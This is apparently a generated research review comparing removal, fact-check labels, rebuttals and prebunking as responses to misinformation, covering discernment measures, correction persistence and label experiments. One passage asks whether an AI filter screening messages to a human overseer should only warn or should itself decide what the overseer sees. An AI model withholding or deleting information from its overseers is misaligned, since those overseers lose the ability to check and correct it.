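# Labels, corrections, prebunking and removal as responses to manipulative content

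## Four responses to manipulative content and how their effects are measured

Manipulative content is material meant to move people's beliefs or choices by means they would object to if they saw them. It may contain outright falsehoods or true statements arranged to mislead. The four main responses are to remove it, attach a warning label, publish a rebuttal, or prepare readers beforehand, which researchers call prebunking. Social media companies, fact-checkers and governments have tried all four. Academic interest rose sharply after the American presidential election and the Brexit referendum of 2016, and psychologists and political scientists have since run hundreds of studies of how people react to false claims. The four responses are still hard to compare, largely because researchers have measured different things.

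### What each response does to one post

Take a Facebook post with the claim that COVID-19 vaccines contain a tracking microchip.

Removal means preventing the audience from seeing a post or its source. A platform can delete the post, suspend the account behind it or hide the post from people's feeds, and a government can ban the outlet that published it. Karami (2025), in *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation*, distinguishes deletion from "reduction", which means ranking a post so low in the feed that few people see it. Both have the same effect on a reader who never scrolls that far.

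A warning label is a short notice shown with the post that marks it as false, disputed or doubtful. The microchip claim stays readable, although Facebook and Instagram have often covered such posts with a screen that readers must click through.

A rebuttal (also called debunking) gives readers reasons to reject a claim they have already seen. A rebuttal of the claim that vaccines contain tracking devices might include the facts that the published ingredients include no electronics and that a device small enough to fit through the needle would have no power to broadcast anyone's position. The user-written notes that X places under posts combine a label with a brief rebuttal.

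Prebunking happens before the reader sees the manipulative post. It can be a simple warning that false stories about vaccine ingredients are spreading, or a lesson in a common trick, such as inventing a secret plot to explain an ordinary event. Inoculation is the form of prebunking that includes a weakened example of the manipulation. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford explains that people first get a warning that misleading material is coming and then see the material together with its refutation.

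These responses differ in how much choice they leave readers. Removal leaves none, and readers may not even know that a post was removed. Karami notes that the wider community can easily overlook the deletion of a single post, while the suspension of an account is conspicuous. A labelled post stays visible with a judgment attached, usually without the argument for it. A rebuttal includes the argument, which readers can reject. Prebunking leaves the most choice, since nobody has judged the particular post and readers have to decide whether the lesson applies. The order of the last three is open to dispute, because a prebunk that names and refutes the microchip claim steers readers about as firmly as a rebuttal would.

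Whether a response leaves people a choice is a separate question from how well it protects their beliefs. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Empowering Individuals* (2024) presents labels, rebuttals and training as an alternative to content moderation, which raises free-speech concerns. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) share that concern in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. But they say system-level changes, such as demoting false material in search results, could curb its spread more effectively than anything aimed at individuals.

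### Manipulative content and misinformation

Most of the evidence concerns misinformation, which means false or misleading claims, regardless of intent. Whether content is manipulative depends instead on its purpose and method, so an honest mistake can be misinformation without being manipulative. Van der Linden and colleagues give the example of an Associated Press story, since corrected, that reported 500,000 vaccinated ethnic Hungarians in Serbia when the figure covered everyone vaccinated in the country.

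The harder cases contain no false statement. The same authors discuss a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The death was real, and the authorities were investigating it. There was no evidence at the time that the vaccine was the cause, but the headline suggested that it was, and the story became the most shared on Facebook in the first quarter of 2021. Whatever the newspaper intended, a person who reposts the story to frighten others away from vaccination is using a true report manipulatively. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (2023) uses the word "paltering" for misinformation that is not literally false.

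These responses fit paltering less neatly than they fit the microchip post. A "false" label on the doctor story would be inaccurate, and a rebuttal would have to supply missing context because there is no error to correct. Paltering is also harder to study. To score people's judgements, experimenters need an answer key. Fact-checkers' verdicts provide one for false claims, but no comparable key exists for a true story with a misleading slant, because reasonable people disagree about where emphasis becomes deception. This largely explains why researchers have mostly tested plain falsehoods. *What do we study when we study misinformation?* (Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 759 studies published between 2016 and mid-2022, and it too left out studies whose claims were misleading but not clearly inaccurate.

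The omission matters when applying the results to manipulation in general. In Penn Today's *How unflagged, factual content drives vaccine hesitancy* (2024), the sociologist Duncan Watts complains that the literature has "almost universally overlooked" information that is merely biased. Watts and two co-authors estimated that the vaccine posts flagged by Facebook's fact-checkers had 46 times less impact than unflagged content that encouraged doubt about vaccines (Penn Engineering, *Reexamining Misinformation*). According to MIT Sloan (2024), the unflagged material was less persuasive, but far more people saw it.

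### Belief, willingness to share, and spread

Researchers judge the four responses by at least three outcomes, and a success on one is easily mistaken for a success on another.

Experimenters usually measure belief by asking participants to rate the accuracy of a claim, and willingness to share by asking whether they would pass it on. Analysts measure spread by counting views, reposts and links on a platform. Of the 759 studies that Murphy and colleagues reviewed, 78% measured belief, 18% measured willingness to share, and five recorded actual sharing. None recorded whether participants got vaccinated or voted.

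People's willingness to share a story is a poor guide to whether they believe it. Van der Linden and colleagues explain that people share stories they know to be false when they expect social rewards or find the stories interesting or entertaining, and hold back other stories for fear of looking foolish. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng describe American partisans who were good at telling true political claims from false ones, yet were as willing to share false claims as true ones.

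Spread is an even less direct measure of belief, because it also depends on the size of the poster's following, the ranking algorithm and the buttons the platform provides. In 2020 Twitter put warning labels on some misleading election posts and also stopped users from liking them or reposting them without adding a comment. These restrictions would reduce reposts even if every reader believed the posts, so a drop in reposts does not show that beliefs changed. It may still protect people, because fewer of them see the claim.

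Researchers measure the effects of these responses in different ways. The Communication Initiative's *Toolbox of Individual-level Interventions against Online Misinformation* summarises a review by researchers from 25 institutions, who found four experimental set-ups. Experiments on corrections typically record belief in the corrected claim and attitudes to the related issue. In headline experiments, participants rate the accuracy of true and false headlines or say which they would share. Studies of training often test whether people have learned a skill, such as identifying who runs a website, and field studies on social media record what people read and post. A rebuttal's effect on belief and a label's effect on reposts are different outcomes, so comparing them does not show which response works better.

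Experiments also rarely resemble a campaign that repeats its message over months. The studies Murphy and colleagues reviewed usually showed people a sentence or two of text containing misinformation, only once, and fewer than 7% reported any delay before measuring the response.

### The never-exposed baseline

Suppose an experimenter shows the microchip claim to two groups and gives one of them a rebuttal. If the rebutted group believes the claim less, the rebuttal helped. To learn whether removal would have done better, the experimenter also needs a third group of comparable people who never saw the claim. Their beliefs are the never-exposed baseline.

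The baseline is a fair stand-in for perfect removal, which would leave readers in the same condition. It is also a fairer target than zero belief, because some people will have heard about microchips elsewhere or will find the idea plausible when an interviewer mentions it, and removing one post would not have changed that.

In an invented example, people rate their belief in the microchip claim on a scale from 1 to 7. The average is 2.0 in the group that never saw the claim, 4.0 in the group that saw it without correction, and 2.5 in the group that saw it and then read a rebuttal. Exposure raised belief by 2 points, and the rebuttal lowered it by 1.5, or three quarters of the increase. Removing the claim could have lowered these readers' belief by at most another half point. If the rebuttal group had averaged 1.8, below the baseline, seeing the claim with its rebuttal would have left people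 better informed than never seeing it. The same comparison works for labels and prebunking.

Removal in practice falls short of the baseline because moderators act after some people have read the post, copies survive on other sites, and people who notice the deletion may draw their own conclusions. The baseline also covers only false items that moderators were right to remove, so it omits the harm of removing true ones. To detect that kind of harm, researchers also have to measure how people treat true material.

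### Discernment, sensitivity and response bias

A treatment can reduce belief in false claims by making people better at telling true from false, or by making them doubt everything. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that an experiment with only false items cannot distinguish these effects. They recommend showing participants both true and false items and using discernment, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones, as the main outcome. Researchers were slow to adopt this approach, and fewer than 7% of the studies that Murphy and colleagues reviewed reported any measure of discernment.

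Discernment improves on a test that uses only false items, but Altay and Pfänder object that a simple difference between ratings still mixes sensitivity, the ability to tell true from false, with response bias, the general tendency to accept or doubt any item. Counting correct answers has a similar flaw. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a test with equal numbers of true and false items, where a person who believes everything and a person who believes nothing both get half of them right.

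Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell true items from false ones, from response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject items. It assumes that every item gives the reader some impression of truth. This impression is stronger on average for true items than for false ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reader sets a threshold and accepts every item above it. Sensitivity is measured by the distance between the two averages, and response bias by the position of the threshold.

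The usual measure of sensitivity is d-prime:

d-prime = z(share of true items accepted) − z(share of false items accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 40% becomes −0.25. A reader who cannot tell true from false at all has a d-prime of 0. Response bias, c, is the average of the same two z-scores with the sign reversed. It is negative when a reader leans towards answering "true" and positive when they lean towards "false".

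Suppose people accept 70% of true items and 40% of false ones before any treatment, and researchers try two treatments on comparable groups.

| | True items accepted | False items accepted | Difference | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Treatment A | 70% | 25% | 45 points | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| Treatment B | 55% | 26% | 29 points | 0.77 | 0.26 |

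Treatment A helps people tell true items from false ones. Those who received it reject more falsehoods and believe as many true items as before, so d-prime rises from 0.78 to 1.20. Treatment B makes people believe fewer true items as well as fewer false ones, and d-prime stays within about 0.01 of where it was. Testing with false items alone would hardly show this difference, because A cuts acceptance of them by 15 points and B by 14.

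The size of that loss depends on the mix of true and false items people actually see. Guay and colleagues stress that true news is far more common than false news on social media. In a feed of 95 true items and 5 false ones, Treatment B would prevent less than one false belief in the average reader, but also about 14 true ones. Readers also start out less credulous than the example assumes. Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled 67 articles in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* and found that participants already erred on the side of doubting true news. Still, how to weigh false beliefs against missed truths is a matter of judgement. Treatment B might be worth using where one false belief does far more harm than one missed truth. Guay and colleagues ask researchers to state their weights before they collect the data.

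In this example, the simple difference in percentages would have revealed the problem with Treatment B as well as d-prime does. It is less reliable when people accept nearly all items or nearly none. A very trusting reader who has the original d-prime of 0.78 and accepts 95% of true items would accept about 81% of false ones. The difference shrinks from 30 points to 14, although this reader is no worse at telling true from false.

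Gawronski and colleagues add a third factor, myside bias, which is a lower threshold for accepting claims that suit a person's existing views. They argue that poor sensitivity, a low threshold and myside bias are separate reasons people believe false claims, and that each needs its own remedy. A treatment that only raises the threshold could therefore help people who accept nearly everything. At a minimum, they say, no treatment should reduce sensitivity.

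It is therefore good practice to publish the components along with the summary score. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), which reports an experiment with 749 participants, lists each group's average belief in true claims and in false claims next to the gap between them, so readers can check whether a wider gap was accompanied by lower belief in true claims.

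Nearly all of this work concerns the general public, but the same choice arises for an overseer, a person responsible for checking, correcting or stopping an AI system. A filter is an AI system that screens what reaches the overseer and may label, hold back or delete messages. When it detects what looks like manipulation, should it warn the overseer or decide what the overseer sees?

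## Correcting a false claim compared with never letting people see it

Some experiments compare removal with rebuttal directly by assigning people to see a false claim, the claim and a correction, or neither. In the large experiments on political and vaccine claims, people who saw the correction usually ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who never saw the claim. Older laboratory research suggests the opposite, because participants kept relying on a claim after learning that it was wrong.

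### Experiments on claims already in circulation

*The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. A fact-check is a rebuttal published by professional checkers, usually with a verdict such as "false" at the top. Seeing a false claim raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and reading the fact-check lowered belief by at least 0.59 points. By subtraction, people who read the correction ended up about half a point below those who never saw the claim. Fact-checkers had a stake in this result, because the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact initiated the study, according to the GW Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics in *New International Study Shows Fact Checks Significantly Reduce Belief in Misinformation*, although two polling firms collected the data.

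Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, used the same three groups during the 2020 American election season. They ran eight panel experiments with 17,629 participants in total, questioning the same people again later. The 21 false claims included one that Joe Biden wore a hidden wire at a debate and another that Wisconsin had counted more votes than it had registered voters. For each claim, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see nothing, the false claim in something close to its original form, or the false claim followed by a fact-check from the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Participants then said how accurate the claim was and how sure they were. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 100 (certain that it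 is true).

Exposure to a false claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points on average, and the fact-check lowered belief by 10.5. There were 24 tests because three of the claims went to two separate samples. The fact-check significantly reduced belief in 20 tests and significantly increased it in none. The appendix by Coppock and colleagues gives the comparison most relevant to removal, using people who returned for a second survey. Immediately after reading, corrected participants' belief was 6.3 points lower than that of people who had never seen the claim. About a week later, it was still 3.0 points lower.

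Results for individual claims varied widely around these averages. Seeing the claim that Kamala Harris had imprisoned anti-abortion activists raised belief in it by 14 points, and the fact-check lowered belief by 14 points, so the corrected group finished about where it would have been without either. For a claim that Donald Trump had held a Bible upside down, belief among corrected participants was 19 points below that of the never-exposed group at first and 21 points below a week later. For the claim that a Black man invented the light bulb, corrected participants in one of two samples were 5 points above the never-exposed group after a week. The other sample showed no clear difference, and one such result among 24 tests could easily be due to chance.

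Two of the same researchers used the design again in ten countries, including Brazil and Indonesia. For *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, Porter, Velez and Wood (2023) surveyed 10,600 people in the summer of 2021. In every country, they tested the claims that the Gates Foundation profits from vaccines and that mRNA vaccines change a person's DNA, along with a third claim that was popular locally. The gains were smaller than in the earlier study, but the three groups ranked in the same order.

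| | Scale | Exposure raised false belief by | Correction then lowered it by | Corrected group compared with never-exposed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Wood, four countries | 5-point | under 0.07 | at least 0.59 | about 0.5 lower (by subtraction) |
| Coppock and colleagues, United States | 0 to 100 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 6.3 lower at first, 3.0 lower after a week |
| Porter and colleagues, ten countries | 4-point | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.08 lower at first, 0.03 lower after two weeks |

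People who saw a correction could end up believing the false claims less than people who were never exposed to them, because the never-exposed group already held some of these beliefs. In the ten-country study, 51% of that group agreed that the Gates Foundation stood to make enormous profits from the vaccines, and 36% agreed that mRNA vaccines permanently alter DNA. Fact-checks could also reduce these existing beliefs, which removing the content could not do.

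The same explanation limits what these experiments can show about removal. Coppock and colleagues deliberately chose claims that were already popular, and on average 13 days had passed since each first appeared online. Some of the "never-exposed" participants must have seen them before the survey. The group therefore represents removal after a claim has spread, and using it probably understates how effective early removal would be. Participants were also shown the fact-check directly, and Porter and colleagues doubt that people outside a survey read fact-checks so closely.

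### How quickly the gains fade

The effects of corrections in the American experiments faded faster than first reported. The published article by Coppock and colleagues reported that 66% of the initial effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two, but both figures came from an earlier version of the analysis. The *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* replaces them with 48.9% and 34.3%. The second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the errata withdraws the claim of an effect beyond two weeks. Only six claims were included in the third survey, which measured effects after more than two weeks. The effect of the correction persisted almost completely for one of them, about Trump's reaction to the separation of migrant children from their parents, and there was no reliable effect left for the other five.

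Other estimates are similar. Coppock and colleagues report that about 40% of the effect in Porter and Wood's experiments remained two weeks later, with a detectable improvement on 11 of the 17 issues they followed up. In the ten-country study the share was 39%, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). A comparable study of COVID-19 claims by Carey and colleagues (2022) found no lasting effect in either the United States or Great Britain. Overall, a single correction seems to lose at least half its effect within a couple of weeks, and some corrections lose all of it.

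Fading does not by itself make rebuttal worse than removal. The percentages describe how far corrected people remained below the never-exposed group, so a correction that faded completely would leave the two groups level. On average, corrected people drifted back towards the never-exposed group's level but did not pass it.

How long the effect of an uncorrected falsehood lasts is harder to establish. Coppock and colleagues were unwilling to send people away misinformed, so at the end of the first survey they showed the fact-checks to everyone who had seen only the false claim. Porter and colleagues did the same. As a result, neither team could measure the effect of exposure alone a week or two later.

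### The continued influence effect

Psychologists were studying corrections long before social media. Their best-known finding is the continued influence effect, which is people's tendency to keep reasoning from a claim after a clear and credible correction, often while remembering the correction. In a classic experiment from the 1990s, Johnson and Seifert had participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that paint and gas cylinders in a storage cupboard had caused the fire, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many still mentioned the paint when they had to explain details of the fire.

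Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis, which statistically pooled many studies of corrections, confirmed that corrections on average leave a small part of a false claim's influence in place. If some influence survives, people who never saw the claim because it was removed are better off than people who saw it and then read a correction.

Chan and Albarracín reported a more pessimistic result in 2023. They pooled experiments on misinformation about scientific subjects such as vaccines and climate change, and concluded that attempts to debunk it were on average unsuccessful. After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect was d = 0.11, where d = 1 would be a difference of one standard deviation between groups. The margin of error ran from −0.04 to 0.26, which includes zero. Many readers took this to mean that correcting science claims does not work.

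That reading is wrong because the average mixes two quantities, as Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. The correction effect is how much less people believe a false claim after seeing a rebuttal than people who saw only the claim. The persistence effect is how much more corrected people still believe the claim than people who never saw it, or than they did themselves at the start. Chan and Albarracín gave the persistence effects a minus sign and pooled them with the correction effects.

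If exposure to a false claim raises belief by two points and a rebuttal lowers it by one, the correction effect is plus one and the persistence effect, which measures the belief that remains, is minus one. Their average is zero, although the rebuttal undid half the increase. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) compares this to a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had failed. Simmons separated the two kinds of effect and got d = 0.48 for correction and d = −0.39 for persistence.

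Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend the combined figure. Only 28% of the experiments reported both effects, so pooling let them use all the data for their main aim, which was to study the conditions that make corrections work better. They also found that researchers who study correction seemed to leave failed corrections unpublished, while researchers who study persistence seemed to leave out cases where little persisted. Combining the two sets of results made the record look more balanced. These are fair reasons for pooling if the aim is to compare conditions, but an average near zero is still not evidence that rebuttals fail, and Chan and Albarracín write that they never suggested it was. Their estimate for correction alone is d = 0.39, with a margin of error from 0.28 to 0.50. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of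 Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, also found that the correction effect became significant under other statistical methods.

Without the headline figure, the case for removal depends on the persistence effect, which compares corrected people with people who never saw the claim. In the science studies, the corrected people did worse. The estimate of −0.39 is too large if small effects went unpublished, and Simmons warns against quoting either of his averages because the underlying studies differ so much. Even so, the effect is in the opposite direction to the one Coppock and colleagues found.

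### Unfamiliar claims and the familiarity backfire effect

A rebuttal normally has to repeat the claim it rebuts. Some psychologists feared that when the claim was new to the audience, readers might remember it but forget that it was false, and so believe it more than if nobody had mentioned it. They called this the familiarity backfire effect, and for years guides for journalists and teachers advised against repeating myths.

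The evidence that repeating a false claim to correct it can make people believe it more has always been thin. The clearest demonstration was an unpublished study of a flyer that listed "myths" and "facts" about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, readers misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts. But when Cameron and colleagues tested the same flyer with a week's delay, it reduced misconceptions more than material that gave only the facts.

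Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, designed three experiments with 1,718 participants to make it as likely as possible that corrections would spread false claims to people who hadn't heard them. They had a separate group rate 48 claims and picked six true and six false ones that hardly anyone had heard of. One of the true claims was that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. They compared four groups, who saw nothing, only the claims, only the fact-checks, or the claims followed by the fact-checks. Each fact-check repeated the claim with the word "TRUE" or "FALSE" and a tick or a cross. They deliberately left out explanations, which make a correction easier to remember. By this report's definitions, these fact-checks were closer to warning labels than to rebuttals.

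The main measure was participants' agreement a week later, rated from 0 to 10, with statements that would follow from a claim without repeating it. This indirect measure detects people who reason from a falsehood they would reject if asked about it directly.

The first experiment, with 371 people, produced a small backfire. Those who had seen only the fact-checks scored 5.40 on the false claims, against 5.06 for those who had seen nothing. When the researchers asked about the claims directly, the two groups scored almost the same (4.39 and 4.38). The backfire did not recur in the second experiment, in which the researchers tested 939 people, some groups almost immediately and others after a week.

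| Average agreement with statements implied by the false claims (0 to 10) | Tested almost immediately | Tested after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the claims | 5.22 | 5.51 |
| Saw only the fact-checks | 3.65 | 4.99 |
| Saw the claims, then the fact-checks | 3.49 | 4.98 |

The never-exposed group, which took the test once, scored 5.01. Corrected people scored well below this baseline right after reading, but within a week they had risen to it, while those who had seen only the claims had moved above it. By then, a bare "FALSE" had about the same effect as removal would have had. Across all three experiments, including one that put extra demands on participants' attention, Ecker and colleagues found substantial evidence against a backfire effect and concluded that repeating a false claim to correct it is safe.

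This is a stronger test of removal than the election experiments, because the claims were new to most participants. But the stakes were low, since few people have reason to care what Scotland's national animal is.

### Why the studies disagree

In all these experiments, correcting a false claim was better than leaving it unanswered. The results differ on whether corrected people end up above or below the baseline set by people who never saw the claim, and much of that difference comes from how the experimenters introduced the claim.

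In most studies of continued influence, participants are first given the false information as fact. Ecker and colleagues note that their participants instead saw claims with no indication of whether they were true, which probably produced weaker belief and left less for the correction to undo. The election claims appeared in Facebook posts and videos, which many participants would have treated with suspicion. A falsehood does more damage when readers have no reason to doubt its source, and a correction is then less likely to undo all of that damage.

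The baseline level of belief also matters. Nobody arrives at an experiment believing that paint caused a fire in an imaginary warehouse, so a correction can at best return people to where they started, and any shortfall counts as persistence. If a third of the population already accepts a rumour, a correction can reduce belief below its level before the exposure. This would explain why the same kind of rebuttal looks worse than removal in one literature and better in the other, although no experiment has deliberately varied the baseline to test this.

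Results also depend on the type of question. In the first experiment by Ecker and colleagues, the backfire appeared only in answers to indirect questions. The direct questions repeated the claim, which may have reminded people of its correction. The large political and vaccine experiments asked about each claim directly, so they may have missed some of the influence that the laboratory studies were designed to find.

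Overall, the results favour rebutting a rumour that is already widespread over removing it, provided people read the rebuttal. The case for removal is stronger when a claim is new, comes from a trusted source and has not yet reached its audience.

### The same tag before, during or after a headline

If people forget corrections, it may help to deliver them when they are easier to remember. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) tested this in two nearly identical experiments with 2,683 participants. Everyone read 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media and rated the accuracy of each on a four-point scale. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, and a third saw it just after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same 36 headlines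 again without tags.

Tags shown after the headline worked best. They reduced the misclassification of headlines a week later by 25.3% compared with the control group, while tags shown alongside the headline reduced it by 8.6%. Tags shown before the headline had no reliable benefit, since they increased misclassification by 6.6% in the first experiment and reduced it by 5.7% in the second.

The early tag worked less well, which is probably the opposite of what most people would have guessed. A reader who knows in advance that a headline is false never has to change their mind, so the early tag should have worked better if false beliefs survived because people refuse to revise them. Brashier and colleagues think instead that people store both the headline and its correction, and that the memory of the correction fades faster. If so, the difficulty is getting people to remember the tag.

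A tag shown after readers judge a headline tells them whether they were right, like the answer to a quiz question. Earlier research on learning shows that people remember such feedback better when it surprises them, either because they were confident but wrong or because they guessed correctly. When the tag comes first, readers may stop paying attention to the headline and so never connect it with the word "false".

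Late tags have a narrower advantage over simultaneous ones than the misclassification percentages suggest, because those percentages cover both true and false headlines. Much of the gain came from true headlines, which people were more likely to recognise as true a week later if the tag had come afterwards. For false headlines alone, tags shown after and alongside the headline both lowered belief, by 0.12 and 0.08 points on the four-point scale, and the difference was not statistically significant. These results are therefore a good reason to choose later tags if the aim includes helping readers trust accurate news, but little reason to prefer them if the only aim is to stop falsehoods.

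The result could be stronger or weaker outside the laboratory. Half the headlines in the experiment were false, a far higher share than on social media, and a rarer "false" tag might be more surprising and so more memorable. But participants had to rate every headline before they saw the late tag. People who scroll past without forming an opinion have no judgement to correct, so the late tag would have less of an advantage.

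The experiment also provides little evidence about prebunking in the wider sense. The early tag was a one-word verdict on a single headline and, unlike inoculation games and videos, didn't teach people how manipulation works. The experiment didn't test removal either, because the control group had also read the headlines. Brashier and colleagues write that ideally people would not see misinformation at all, because even one exposure makes a fake headline seem truer.

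### Repeated exposure, missed corrections and misleading truths

The three-group experiments typically showed a false claim once and corrected it minutes later. Coppock and colleagues accept that misinformation may cause harm only after many more exposures than they tested. Repetition should also favour removal, because a reader who meets the claim again a fortnight later has lost at least half the benefit of the first rebuttal, and someone would have to supply another. Removing the source prevents each new exposure. This evidence does not show how far repeated rebuttals could keep up with repeated claims.

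A more practical weakness of rebuttal is that many people who see the claim never see the correction. The experiments' averages give a rough estimate of how many would need to see it. In the American study, uncorrected readers' belief ended 4.3 points above the baseline, and reading the fact-check lowered belief by 10.5 points. Average belief among everyone exposed would therefore return to the baseline if about 41% of them (4.3 divided by 10.5) read the fact-check. The same calculation gives at most 12% for the four-country study and 56% for the ten-country one. These figures assume that people who find a fact-check react to it as survey participants did, and they cover only the first few minutes. Even if the average returned to the baseline, a large group would still be misinformed, because better-informed people would offset them in the average.

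Real fact-checks probably do not reach such shares of the audience. PolitiFact's articles about the claims that suited Republicans in the American study averaged about 139,000 views each over eight weeks, and those about claims that suited Democrats averaged about 45,000. Posts claiming that Republican voters had received pens that voting machines could not read were shared 127,000 times, and each share could reach many people. There may also be little overlap between the people who see a false claim and those who read the fact-check. Even those who open a fact-check may only skim it. The corrections worked best on the kinds of participants who spent longest reading them, whereas the false claims, which were short and simple, worked about equally well on everyone.

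Manipulators also want to change more than beliefs. In the American experiments, misinformation lowered people's feelings towards the person or group it attacked by 0.74 points on a 100-point scale, and corrections raised them by 0.80, according to the errata. Corrections moved beliefs about 13 times as far as they moved feelings. Porter and colleagues found that neither false claims nor corrections affected people's intention to get vaccinated, though their study could reliably detect only a fairly large change, of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This evidence suggests that a single false claim has little effect on attitudes or plans, and that rebutting it does little to change those formed for other reasons.

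Finally, fact-checkers had already refuted every false claim used in the political and vaccine experiments. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only claims with a published correction. The headline about the "healthy" doctor would not have qualified, and the experiments did not test whether supplying missing context works as well as calling a claim false. They also did not test removing such material. In that case, never seeing the story is less clearly the ideal outcome, because people who never saw it would also have missed a true report.

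## Fact-checkers' warning labels

A warning label puts the fact-checkers' verdict on the post itself, so it can reach people who would never open a fact-check. In American experiments, labels reduced belief in false headlines and willingness to share them by about a quarter. A large experiment in Kenya and Nigeria found no effect on sharing, and a field trial of ratings for whole news sources found no effect on belief.

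### How a fact-check becomes a label

Professional fact-checkers look for false or misleading posts and publish a verdict, and the platform then attaches a warning to the post. Facebook began doing this after the 2016 American election, with the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Instagram and Twitter later added their own warnings.

The labels come in several forms. A footnote is a line of text at the bottom of the post. A tag or stamp puts a word such as "FALSE" on the headline or across the picture. A blur screen covers the picture or video until the reader acknowledges the warning and clicks through, which makes it the closest of these to removal. The wording matters too. Gruzd, Mai and Soares, in *To Share or Not to Share*, cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which the tag "Rated false" lowered a post's perceived accuracy more than "Disputed" did.

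### A reduction of about a quarter

The best evidence that labels work comes from *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024), which combined 21 online experiments with 14,133 participants. The experiments ran in 2021 and 2022, and all participants were in the United States, according to *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024). Participants saw between 12 and 36 true and false headlines. In ten experiments they rated each headline's accuracy, and in the other eleven they said how likely they would be to share it. A randomly chosen group saw warnings on most of the false headlines, and a control group saw none.

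On average, a warning label reduced belief in a false headline by 27.6% and willingness to share it by 24.7%. Martel and Rand were mainly interested in people who distrust fact-checkers, because some researchers had expected labels to fail with them or even to increase their belief in the headlines. In a preliminary survey of 1,000 people, Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, and the gap was wider among those who knew more about the news. Labels still worked on the most distrustful participants, but less well, reducing belief by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7%.

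It is not clear why people respond to warnings from fact-checkers they say they distrust. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy lists several possible explanations. People may think fact-checkers are skilled but choose their targets unfairly. Some Republicans may express distrust mainly because their party's leaders do. A warning may also prompt people to look at the headline again and find their own reasons to doubt it, or make them worry about looking foolish if they share it.

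These percentages are relative reductions in belief. If a false headline would convince 40 of every 100 readers without a label, a 27.6% reduction leaves 29 convinced, and a 12.9% reduction leaves 35. The reduction also applies only to posts that carry a label. If fact-checkers labeled one false post in ten, and each post was equally convincing, total belief in false posts would fall by less than 3%. Martel says in *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) that platforms also need options such as downranking or removal for potentially more harmful content.

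These experiments had no never-exposed group, so they do not show whether removal would have done better than the labels.

The size of the effect varies between experiments. In their review of earlier research, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) concluded that it depends on how a platform implements the label and what the labelled post contains. Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation with an interest in the question, reports the review's ranges for the effect as 13% to 35% on perceived truth and 25% to 46% on willingness to share. Its *Fact-checking works* (2024) also reports that at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who were about to share a false post decided against it when they saw a fact-checker's warning. That figure comes from Meta, which owns both platforms, and has no control group, so some of these people might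 have changed their minds at any extra step before sharing.

The effect of labels may also wear off. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, questioned participants again two weeks later without labels. Belief in the false stories was high again, and people again favoured the ones that suited their party, although two weeks earlier they had known that the stories were false. The effect of a warning shown before the headline lasted slightly better than that of the others, the opposite of what Brashier and colleagues found for one-word tags.

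### No effect on sharing in Kenya and Nigeria

For *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Africa* (2023), Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey recruited Facebook users in Kenya and Nigeria through advertisements and questioned them in a Messenger chat. They first tried 40 combinations of treatments on 4,553 people, then tested the most promising on another 10,683. After the treatment, each person saw two true and two false posts about preventing or curing COVID-19 and said whether they wanted to share each one privately on Messenger or publicly on their timeline. One group saw a fact-check label on the false posts, modelled on Facebook's own.

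Without labels, people wanted to share 44.1% of the false posts. Labels lowered this by about half a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The study was large enough that its margin of error allows for a reduction of at most about 3 points. A 24.7% reduction, the average in Martel and Rand's experiments, would have been 11 points.

These participants did respond to other treatments. Reading Facebook's ten tips for spotting false news reduced their willingness to share false posts by 3.4 points, and being asked to judge the accuracy of an unrelated post reduced it by 2.0 points. Neither treatment clearly reduced the sharing of true posts. The measure could therefore detect small changes, but the labels did not produce any.

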